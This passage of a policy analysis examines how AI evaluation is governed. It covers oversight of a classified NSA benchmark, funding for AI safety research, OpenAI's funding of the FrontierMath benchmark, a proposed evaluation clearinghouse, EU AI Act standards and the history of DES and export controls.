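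The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, accepts that the benchmark should remain classified but objects to how much power the NSA's director has over it. Liu reads the order broadly, as having the same official set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the standard contains a mistake, the person best placed to notice is the one who approved it, and nobody outside the process has both the access and the expertise to catch it.

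A faulty benchmark might miss a dangerous model because the testers had not thought of the right task, and the government would then never ask for early access. It might also count a harmless skill as dangerous and delay a useful product. Developers would probably complain about an unnecessary delay, but they would have little reason to report that their own model had passed too easily.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from its federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres already have secure buildings and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Because their agreements restrict outside work, they do not depend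 on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

Government officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which outside assessors examine a service before the government authorizes its use. She also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Companies would then know how to qualify, and others could more easily notice if officials favoured particular firms.

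The assessors would be more independent of AI developers than of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them, and Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies in charge of the benchmark as an advantage. Those relationships would help the work start quickly, but a research centre that hopes to keep its government contracts may hesitate to tell an important customer that its test is wrong. Even so, a second group of specialists would probably catch some technical errors the NSA had missed, especially if Congress could read its findings.

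Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and money. She considers the cost manageable because the centres already have the staff and facilities, but she doesn't estimate it. If the assessors examined every model, even a one-week check would use almost a quarter of a 30-day review. They could avoid most of that delay by checking the benchmark and the threshold before the NSA used them, then examining only models with disputed or borderline results. That would cost less, but the assessors could miss a model that testers had wrongly scored well below the threshold.

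## Government funding of research on AI safety and evaluation

Before a government can recommend or run a test of AI models, someone has to pay researchers to work out how to measure what the government wants to know. In the 1970s, a few US agencies supplied nearly all the money for open research on cryptography. Governments, philanthropists and AI companies all fund research on AI safety and evaluation, so no single funder has as much leverage as the US government had then. But nobody publishes a reliable total for the field's funding, and each funder can still influence the projects it supports.

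### Who pays for the research

NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, gives annual totals of about $636 million and $655 million for AI research, with no separate total for AI safety. The totals cover AI in every field of science, and some of the money also counts towards NSF's spending on other topics.

There is no such total for the US defence research agencies either. One of their recent commitments is AI Forge, a programme that DARPA and NSF developed with NIST's testing centre. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request for information from universities, described projects of up to a year that would cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more, with several awards a year. According to *About AI Forge*, on the programme's GovSignals platform, the first-round limit was $1.5 million per project, excluding computing. Ten projects at that limit would cost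 $15 million, a little over 2 percent of what NSF spends on AI in a year.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 it awarded 60 grants from more than 800 applications, and AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total funding at £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this, and the other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several philanthropies, and Canadian and Australian government bodies.

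Philanthropic spending is growing quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, says Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is by far the largest funder in the field and expects it to more than double its 2025 donations in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, says it has directed $266 million to reducing AI risks since 2018, up from $89 million at the end of 2025. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, though it also supports other causes. Many of the bulletin's figures are guesses from public information, and the same money can appear twice when one fund gives to another, so the figures can't be reliably added up.

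AI companies also do safety research with their own staff, but no public total exists for their spending on it. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, reports that researchers have no way to apply to the foundation for AI safety funding.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's funding and publications, found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as institutes in several countries joined a field that had had one main donor. Growth in donations since then may have reversed this. Some organizations combine several sources. FAR.AI, a safety research group, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from backers including Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder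 Support* (2026). A group like this can lose one funder and continue its work, which is the protection NSF's advisers wanted for cryptographers in 1981.

### How funders influence methods

A funder's influence begins with the call for proposals. DARPA's AI Forge has fifteen research challenges, five in each of three areas: interpretability (working out why a model behaves as it does), control (keeping a model within the limits its operators set) and adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks). The challenges came largely from a workshop in January 2026 with eight AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA lists no universities among the participants, although universities will do the research. DARPA wrote in its guide for applicants, *AI Forge* (2026), that its focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader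 AI community" towards abilities that national security needs.

A funding agency can also settle a scientific question in advance through the wording of its call for proposals. One AI Forge challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data while in use, which means an enemy could corrupt them gradually. DARPA holds that the benefits outweigh the risks and asks how to make such systems secure. A researcher who suspects that the military should not use them at all would struggle to fit a project on that question into the call.

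In another challenge, DARPA asks for tests that disrupt a model's surroundings to show how it fails, because it believes fixed benchmarks do not reliably predict performance in real use. DARPA may well be right, but the call favours one family of methods over another. NIST's testing centre, which helped plan AI Forge, has also worked on a fixed benchmark, DualChem. In Britain, AISI has revised the priorities for one of its grant schemes to match its research agenda more closely.

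Funders also choose who judges the proposals. In AI Forge, a Governing Council selects teams to present at a "Pitch Day", picks the winners and later watches them demonstrate their results. The programme's sponsors include NSF, US Cyber Command, the armed services and the intelligence community. Because AI Forge exists to serve national security, its judges can openly prefer a project for its security value, whereas the NSA's reviewers could comment only on a proposal's technical content under the 1977 agreement with NSF. Each university may submit only one abstract per round, so its administrators may have to turn down some researchers before the council sees their ideas.

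The Alignment Project involves its funders more closely in shaping proposals. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spend four weeks refining their plans with a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors then assesses the applications, but each funder may also score them by its own criteria. The guidance did not require funders to stay out of project selection, but OpenAI, which joined after AISI wrote it, said that its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*.

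Few universities can afford large experiments on the most advanced models, so access to models and computing can matter as much as cash. AI Forge's first round offers access through the cloud and does not support researchers who want to host models themselves. A company's ordinary online service typically shows a model's answers but not the internal calculations that many interpretability researchers study. If AI Forge provides only that kind of service, researchers will be unable to use some methods. The companies may also gain influence. DARPA's web page *AI Forge* offers them a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems.

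The Alignment Project's reporting rules protect public money, but they suit research with predictable results. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers have reported on agreed milestones, and its staff review the final report to see whether the team delivered everything it promised. AISI also expects grant holders to attend regular progress meetings. A team that discovers after two months that its method does not work may have learned something important, yet it has to renegotiate its milestones or risk a delayed payment. Short grants add to this pressure. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects AISI funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general.

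AI Forge's publication terms are much freer than the ones Leonard Adleman faced, which required him to offer NSF a review of any results that might need classification. AI Forge projects must be fundamental research, the category that NSDD-189 protects, and DARPA wants researchers to share their results under permissive open-source licences. DARPA told universities that would not share intellectual property not to take part. The rules on who may take part are stricter than those on publication. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs approval before the pitch stage. A university could therefore choose a weaker proposal because its team would be easier to clear.

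The prospect of renewal gives a funder influence over people who already have grants. In February 2026 AISI announced that applications for the next round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. AISI later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had counted on a second round had to find another funder or adapt their plans to a different scheme. AI Forge awards last twelve months, but DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, so a team seeking more money may have to work on different challenges.

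### Changes in US science funding

In 2025 and 2026 the US government gave AI a larger place in a science budget it was trying to cut. AI Forge follows an instruction in President Trump's AI Action Plan, which named the programme's three research areas. NSF also gave AI priority in its 2026 budget request, as one of three "critical activities", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. For 2027, NSF said its main themes, including AI, supported the administration's priorities.

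NSF awarded 8,377 grants in the 2025 fiscal year, a fall of 21 percent, according to AIMBE (2026), an American institute for medical and biological engineering. Congress gave the foundation $8.75 billion for 2026, but the president requested less than $4 billion for 2027. Political Science Now's *A Review and Analysis of the FY2027 President’s Budget Request* reports that he also proposed eliminating NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. That directorate accounted for only $12 million to $15 million of NSF's annual AI funding, but its subjects include how people use technology and how it affects them. If Congress agrees to close it, studies of AI's effects on people could become harder to fund.

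Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027 but promised $5 billion for AI in science. The money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, according to Scientific American. It would pay for using AI to make discoveries, which is different from studying whether AI is safe.

These decisions changed what the government offered to fund, but there is no good evidence yet that researchers changed topics as a result. Nearly 130 universities answered DARPA's request for information, but responses were at most eight pages long and did not commit anyone to new research. University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, a notice to its staff, asked which of the three AI Forge areas their work supported, which professors could answer by relabeling existing projects.

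Past data also give some reason to doubt that research quickly follows grants. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that money and scientific attention rarely rose together. Interpretability received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. The grant total probably understates the resources behind interpretability, because AI companies pay their own staff to study it, but the comparison still suggests that a subject can grow without many outside grants, at least when companies are interested. Research that companies have little reason to pay for may depend more on funding from governments and philanthropists.

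### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A private funder can also influence how researchers measure AI. OpenAI did so with FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that the group approached several possible funders before making an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems, and Epoch could not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

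Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark but received an answer only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model, which set a record on FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Most thought only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI's contract only partly explains why they weren't told, because it allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Epoch admitted it should have been more open with them.

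When Epoch disclosed the funding, it did not say that OpenAI could see most of the problems and their solutions. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, made the omission public. Epoch replied that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders could not check. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by comparing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best.

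Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quoted him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. Epoch was preparing 50 problems for that test. OpenAI would own the problems and see the questions, but would not receive the solutions.

A set of 50 can expose a large unfair advantage but not a small one. Suppose a model can solve a quarter of such problems. The standard error of its score on 50 of them is

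√(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.061

or 6.1 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 12 points either way. If access to the solutions had raised the model's score on the other 250 problems by five points, the comparison would probably miss it.

OpenAI's influence had limits. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, so OpenAI could not suppress a poor result. OpenAI's money also helped create a demanding test that could be used on other companies' models. But OpenAI was the only developer with access to most of the answers, and readers of its score did not know that at first.

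### The clearinghouse proposal

An AI company that pays for an assessment of its model usually also chooses the assessor, so an assessor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes that a federal clearinghouse choose the assessor instead. The clearinghouse would accredit assessors who met minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

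A developer could no longer look for the most lenient firm, or punish a critical one by hiring another next time. The fees could also help new assessors enter the market. The plan gives developers less control over their assessors than companies have under the US system for auditing public companies, which Garcia and Siegel Singh use as one of their models. An independent board oversees those auditors, but each company still selects and pays its own.

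Governments also test AI models, though the US centre no longer publishes its reports on them. Garcia and Siegel Singh therefore exaggerate when they write that safety claims about AI "rely entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have picked.

Because the fees are optional, a large developer that disliked its results could leave and stop paying. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so the clearinghouse might not survive the loss of one or two. Compulsory fees would reduce this danger, but the industry would oppose them more.

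The assessors would come to depend on the clearinghouse for accreditation, assignments and some of their income. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to partisan influence, and a federal clearinghouse could have the same weakness. CAISSI is a warning, because it reports informally to the White House even though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

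Political officials could use accreditation to exclude assessors they distrust. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have already attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors support much AI safety research. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors under a separate White House agreement with AI companies. She has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells accredited assessments.

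The minimum standards would also influence methods. An assessor whose income depended on meeting the standards would have little reason to spend time on a risk they left out. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system could overlook the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. The clearinghouse could make this less likely by setting aside some of its fees for assessors to test new methods, and by letting someone outside the clearinghouse decide which methods to fund.

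## European and international AI standards

The clearinghouse proposed for the United States would need minimum standards that nobody has written yet. The European Union (EU) requested its own AI standards in 2023 and cited the first one in October 2026. These standards support the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Companies that sell such systems must manage risks, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. Legislators left most of the technical detail to private standards bodies.

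### How a harmonised standard works

The EU has regulated product safety in a similar way since 1985. Legislators set the essential requirements, and experts work out the details in a harmonised standard. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, explained the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The Commission sends a request to one or more recognised standards bodies. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose 34 members are national standards bodies.
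2. Experts draft the standard in a committee. CEN and CENELEC had set up a joint committee on AI, known as JTC 21, in 2021.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to public comment, which people submit through the national bodies. The national bodies then vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its request. If the text passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

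Citation gives the standard its legal effect, known as the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

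The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Seven of its officials observe the committee's work. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they do not vote or write the text. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the law, but it told the Ombudsman that it has no power over the technical content of a standard that complies.

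### Why companies follow an optional standard

A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but it must then work out for itself what the law requires. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives the example of Article 9 of the Act. The article requires the risk to health, safety and fundamental rights that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but legislators did not define the word. A company that chooses its own threshold may have to defend it years later to a regulator who disagrees.

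For some products, the choice also affects who assesses them. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI do this only if it has also applied standards or official specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for the AI. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

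A harmonised standard gives companies a stronger incentive than the government's endorsement of DES gave private buyers, because companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled that these standards form part of EU law, even though private bodies write them. Standards bodies had usually sold them, but in 2024 the court ruled that the public has a right to see the ones with legal effect.

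Following a standard does not guarantee a good result. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to specify a process, which can "make enforcement of an outcome harder". A company might take every prescribed step to find bias in its data and still sell a system that discriminates. A regulator would then have to challenge a company that had done what the standard required.

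### The delay

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025. That February, about a dozen of its officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced "exceptional" measures to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), CEN and CENELEC could also skip the final vote on a draft if the national bodies had approved it at the public comment stage. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members thought the faster procedure could undermine consensus.

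The first standard to come out was EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a company should organise, control and document its work on an AI system throughout the system's life. It had no special legal effect until the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. After EN 18286 came out, Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website, still listed the standards on risk management and trustworthiness as drafts.

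The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, before the Commission had cited any standard. In July the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, postponed them. Systems in sensitive fields such as hiring now have until 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. The legislators blamed the delay partly on the late standards and partly on missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

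ETUC reported in December 2025 that the Commission had proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The committee's progress would then have partly determined when the law took effect. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, so companies will have to comply even if the remaining standards are late again.

Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission bypass the committee by adopting "common specifications", which it writes itself and which give companies the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, because it valued the consensus behind standards, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Until then it might fill gaps with guidance. Even unused, the power gives the Commission some leverage, since a committee that ignores its objections could lose control of the text. That leverage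 would be greater if the Commission seemed more willing to use the power.

### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched the networking site LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added some whom others had named in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. It found 143 people:

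| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which had only one person there. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, including four people each from Microsoft and IBM.

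The count relies mostly on what people wrote about themselves, and the group could not confirm every membership. It also missed many members, because the Commission put the total at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the list left out 57, and corporations and consultancies could have made up anywhere from 39 percent of the committee (if none of the 57 worked for them) to 68 percent (if all did). Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants may be more likely to mention it because doing so could attract clients.

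The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group had launched in March 2025. The results are on a platform that outsiders cannot open, and the Commission did not give a response rate. Some of the independents may also be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted separately. Neither figure establishes industry's share.

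In a reply attached to the Commission's, CEN and CENELEC defended the process by explaining that anyone interested can comment on a draft and that their national members then vote on it. They added that they had done more than usual to inform the public about the AI standards. The voting rule does limit what a company can gain by sending more experts. Microsoft has no vote of its own, and each national delegation must present the position its committee at home reached by consensus.

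A large company can join the national committee in each country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions, then realizing that "they all have the same line manager". Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, and 30 of the Dutch committee's 52 members came from industry. National voting therefore protects small countries from large ones better than it protects consumers or workers from industry.

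Taking part is also expensive. Members pay fees to their national body, and experts usually cover their own travel. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) drew on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI. It found that participation was unequal and that compliance would be expensive, particularly for startups.

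The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests in standards work. Their average annual grants range from €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. The grants have to cover every subject, not just AI. None of the four can vote. ETUC (2026) described its right to give a formal opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". It told standards officials in January that it did not have 34 experts to send to the 34 national bodies, where it could have influenced votes.

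These organisations have some influence on the drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell which clauses any of them changed, because the minutes are confidential.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy in July 2025. The Commission replied that drafts and minutes are not yet law, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In her decision of 25 November 2026, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews standards meaningfully before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness, according to the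 European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission's distinction between drafts and law is legally coherent, but it gives the public a right to read a standard only after negotiations over it have ended.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The committee could start from ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, which the international bodies ISO and IEC had published in 2023. CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards that satisfy European law. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also editing the European standard on the same subject. Using the international standard for the AI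 Act would have meant less new work for companies that already followed it.

The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, mainly because of how it treats risk. Risk in the standard means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to other people against its own opportunities and profit, whereas risk in the AI Act means danger to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Hallensleben added that the standard deals with an organisation's processes, while the Act regulates products. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and departing from the rest. The argument delayed work on what became EN 18286 by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that companies had wanted the delay, but they offered no proof.

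The NSA, as the only expert adviser to NBS, had far more control over DES than any participant had over EN 18286. In JTC 21, technology companies supplied many of the experts and much of the early text, the national bodies held the votes, and the Commission could refuse to cite the result. Companies can shape the wording as much as governments can, and probably more in the working groups, where experts do not speak for their countries. The Commission has the most power before drafting, when it chooses the subjects, and afterward, when it decides whether to cite the standard. Approval by national vote is also easier to check than the IETF chairs' judgment of consensus in the post-quantum dispute.

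### The international network's guidance

Governments had more direct control over a document on testing AI models that their AI institutes issued in July 2026 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), known until recently as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), advises outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and score the answers automatically, often with another AI model.

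Evaluators should first write down why they are running a test and exactly what ability they want to measure. They should then read the benchmark's questions where possible, check that it is neither too easy nor too hard to separate the models, and consider whether developers may have trained on it. When comparing models, they should always score the answers the same way. But they may need to prompt each model differently to find the best it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weaker than it is.

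NAAIMES also warns that automatic scoring can lead evaluators to test abilities that a computer can easily grade, even when they want to measure something else. It recommends that they compare a sample of the automatic scores with human judgments. The guidance does not cover how to build a new test, how to interpret the results, attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, or studies of human uplift. An evaluator could follow all of it and still know little about how a model would respond to a determined attacker.

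A company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to organise its management of AI as a whole, whereas an evaluator uses the network's guidance to run a particular kind of test on a model. A company with well-run procedures may still test its models badly, and a good test does not show that the company will act on the result.

The United States did much to shape the network's guidance. NAAIMES based the guidance on existing advice, "most notably" NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, and refers readers to that draft for more detail on several points. In February, NIST had written that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's testing centre, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other members contributed too. The guidance recommends software from Britain and Singapore, and it gives evaluators more specific advice than NIST's draft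 on drawing out a model's full abilities. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), UK AISI calls the guidance the network's first best-practice document and expects later ones to pay particular attention to AI agents.

The network's guidance is voluntary and following it brings no presumption of conformity, but it could still help companies that have to satisfy European regulators. The harmonised standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, can use a voluntary EU code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires their evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are supposed to measure. A developer could cite the guidance as evidence that its tests meet those conditions, though the regulator could disagree.

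## Whether grants and standards can do the work of a ban

An AI developer can ignore official advice on testing, just as a manufacturer in 1977 could sell a cipher other than DES and a professor could turn down the NSA's money. Whether such optional measures can replace a ban depends on what the government wants to prevent. In the 1970s NSA officials hoped to stop knowledge of strong ciphers from spreading and foreign governments from using them. The knowledge spread anyway, though the ciphers themselves came into use more slowly. The NSA's influence over grants and standards was only one of several causes of that delay.

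### The growth of public cryptography

In 1982 Wallerstein described a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year. The field was already growing. *The People Behind the Code* (Fernandez, 2014) reports that the first CRYPTO conference, in 1981, had about 100 attendees. By 1982 there were so many meetings on cryptography that some people at CRYPTO set up an international association to coordinate them (Kahn, 1983, *Accounts of IACR Formation*). Attendance at CRYPTO peaked at 500 around the turn of the century and then settled at 300 to 400.

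In *On the growth of cryptography*, Rivest (2026) reports that the association has about 1,600 members in 74 countries. He counts about 200 papers a year at its conferences and workshops and another 600 that researchers post online. He reused many slides from an earlier lecture, so some of these numbers are probably old. An unofficial copy of the Cryptology ePrint Archive's *Listing for 2026* (2026) includes at least 648 papers.

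DES contributed to this growth. Before DES, academics had few ciphers to practise on. Landau (2000), in *Standing the Test of Time*, explains that DES gave them a published cipher that the NSA had certified as secure, which helped a research community to form. The designers of the AES finalists later chose their operations and numbers of rounds partly in response to attacks that this community had developed. Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, credits the publication of DES with creating the modern academic discipline. He also traces public-key cryptography to DES, which is less convincing, because Diffie, one of its inventors, and Landau (2000) treat it as a separate development in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*.

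The NSA may not have expected DES to have this effect. In *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier reported that the agency had, off the record, called DES one of its biggest mistakes. It had supposedly thought the cipher would be implemented only in hardware, but NBS published enough detail for people to write software. The story is second-hand, and the NSA had cleared the cipher for publication in 1975. But the standard that some NSA officials had hoped would drive out competing ciphers also helped train a generation of codebreakers outside the agency.

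The NSA's lead over academics seems to have shrunk as well. IBM's designers knew about differential cryptanalysis 16 years before academics published it. In 1999 academics found a weakness in SHA, an NSA method for computing a short fingerprint of a message, and the agency said it had found the flaw only four years earlier. Schneier guessed in 2004 that academics were perhaps a couple of years behind. These comparisons cover only what the NSA has disclosed, so its real lead may have been longer.

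Cryptography might still have grown faster without the NSA, because nobody knows which projects researchers dropped or never proposed. The agency's best chance to slow the field was probably the grant proposal that led to RSA. Stanford Magazine infers from an internal history that the NSA would have tried to derail the proposal if its reviewers had understood it. Even that might only have caused a delay. Rivest notes that Ralph Merkle invented public-key cryptography independently of Diffie and Hellman, and that three British government cryptographers had secretly worked out both the idea and the RSA method before the Americans did. Blocking one grant is unlikely to suppress an idea that several people reach within a few years.

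### The slow spread of strong ciphers

In 2000, more than two decades after the government adopted DES, Diffie and Landau still called the share of the world's communications protected by cryptography "minuscule". One reason was that encryption is hard to build securely into a communication system. Another was that buyers had to spend a lot at the start and got little of the benefit unless nearly everyone they communicated with had encryption too. Inman said, "You had a supply but no demand for it." Hellman added that even people who used strong ciphers often chose bad keys or made other mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

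Low demand for encryption made it easier for the NSA to pick out messages worth recording. Listening equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message, and an encrypted one stands out when few people use encryption. Diffie and Landau argue that if even a few percent of the world's messages had been encrypted, the agency would have faced a formidable barrier, even with weak 40-bit keys.

DES had mixed effects for the NSA. Its short key limited the strength of the encryption, but an official standard made encryption easier to buy and sell. By the early 1990s, according to the NSA's own history, DES was the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world and was common outside the United States despite export limits. Inman later told Stanford Magazine that the aim had been to protect individuals and companies from competitors, but not from a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort.

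Users could also get around the short key legally. Encrypting a message twice with two different DES keys might seem to give the strength of a 112-bit key, but Landau explains why it hardly helps. An attacker who has one message and its encrypted form can encrypt the message with every possible key, decrypt the encrypted form with every possible key, and look for a match in the middle. This takes about

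2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷

operations, only twice as many as a search for a single key, though the attacker also has to store an enormous list. Encrypting three times defeats the shortcut. NIST's retrospective says that NBS and Walter Tuchman of IBM already knew in the 1970s that triple encryption could extend the key to 112 or 168 bits, although NBS did not stress this when it answered its critics. Academics proposed the method in 1985, by Schneier's account, and people with more sensitive data used it for years. They had to accept three times as much computation, but nobody had to give them permission.

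Export controls restricted companies more. As long as the government classed encryption products as munitions, an exporter needed a licence that named the product and the customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a manufacturer that sold through dealers often did not know who the final customer would be. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could have built a stronger version for the home market, but doing so would have been expensive, and the stronger version would still have had to work with the weaker one. Diffie and Landau conclude that the government could control the deployment of cryptography but not research on it, and that export rules were "remarkably effective" at reducing its use inside the United States as well as abroad.

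The export rules worked less well against free software. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer, wrote PGP, an email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not challenge it.

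The effects of export controls and of the NSA's other influence are hard to separate because they often fell on the same companies. When IBM agreed to a 56-bit key, it was dealing with an agency that would evaluate its cipher and also advised on its export licence. The World Wide Web greatly increased demand for encryption in the 1990s, as Rivest points out, and the government relaxed the export rules over the same period, so any growth in the use of strong ciphers after 2000 could be due to either. The National Academies warned in 1996 that abolishing the export rules would not guarantee foreign sales, partly because companies needed time to fit encryption into their existing systems.

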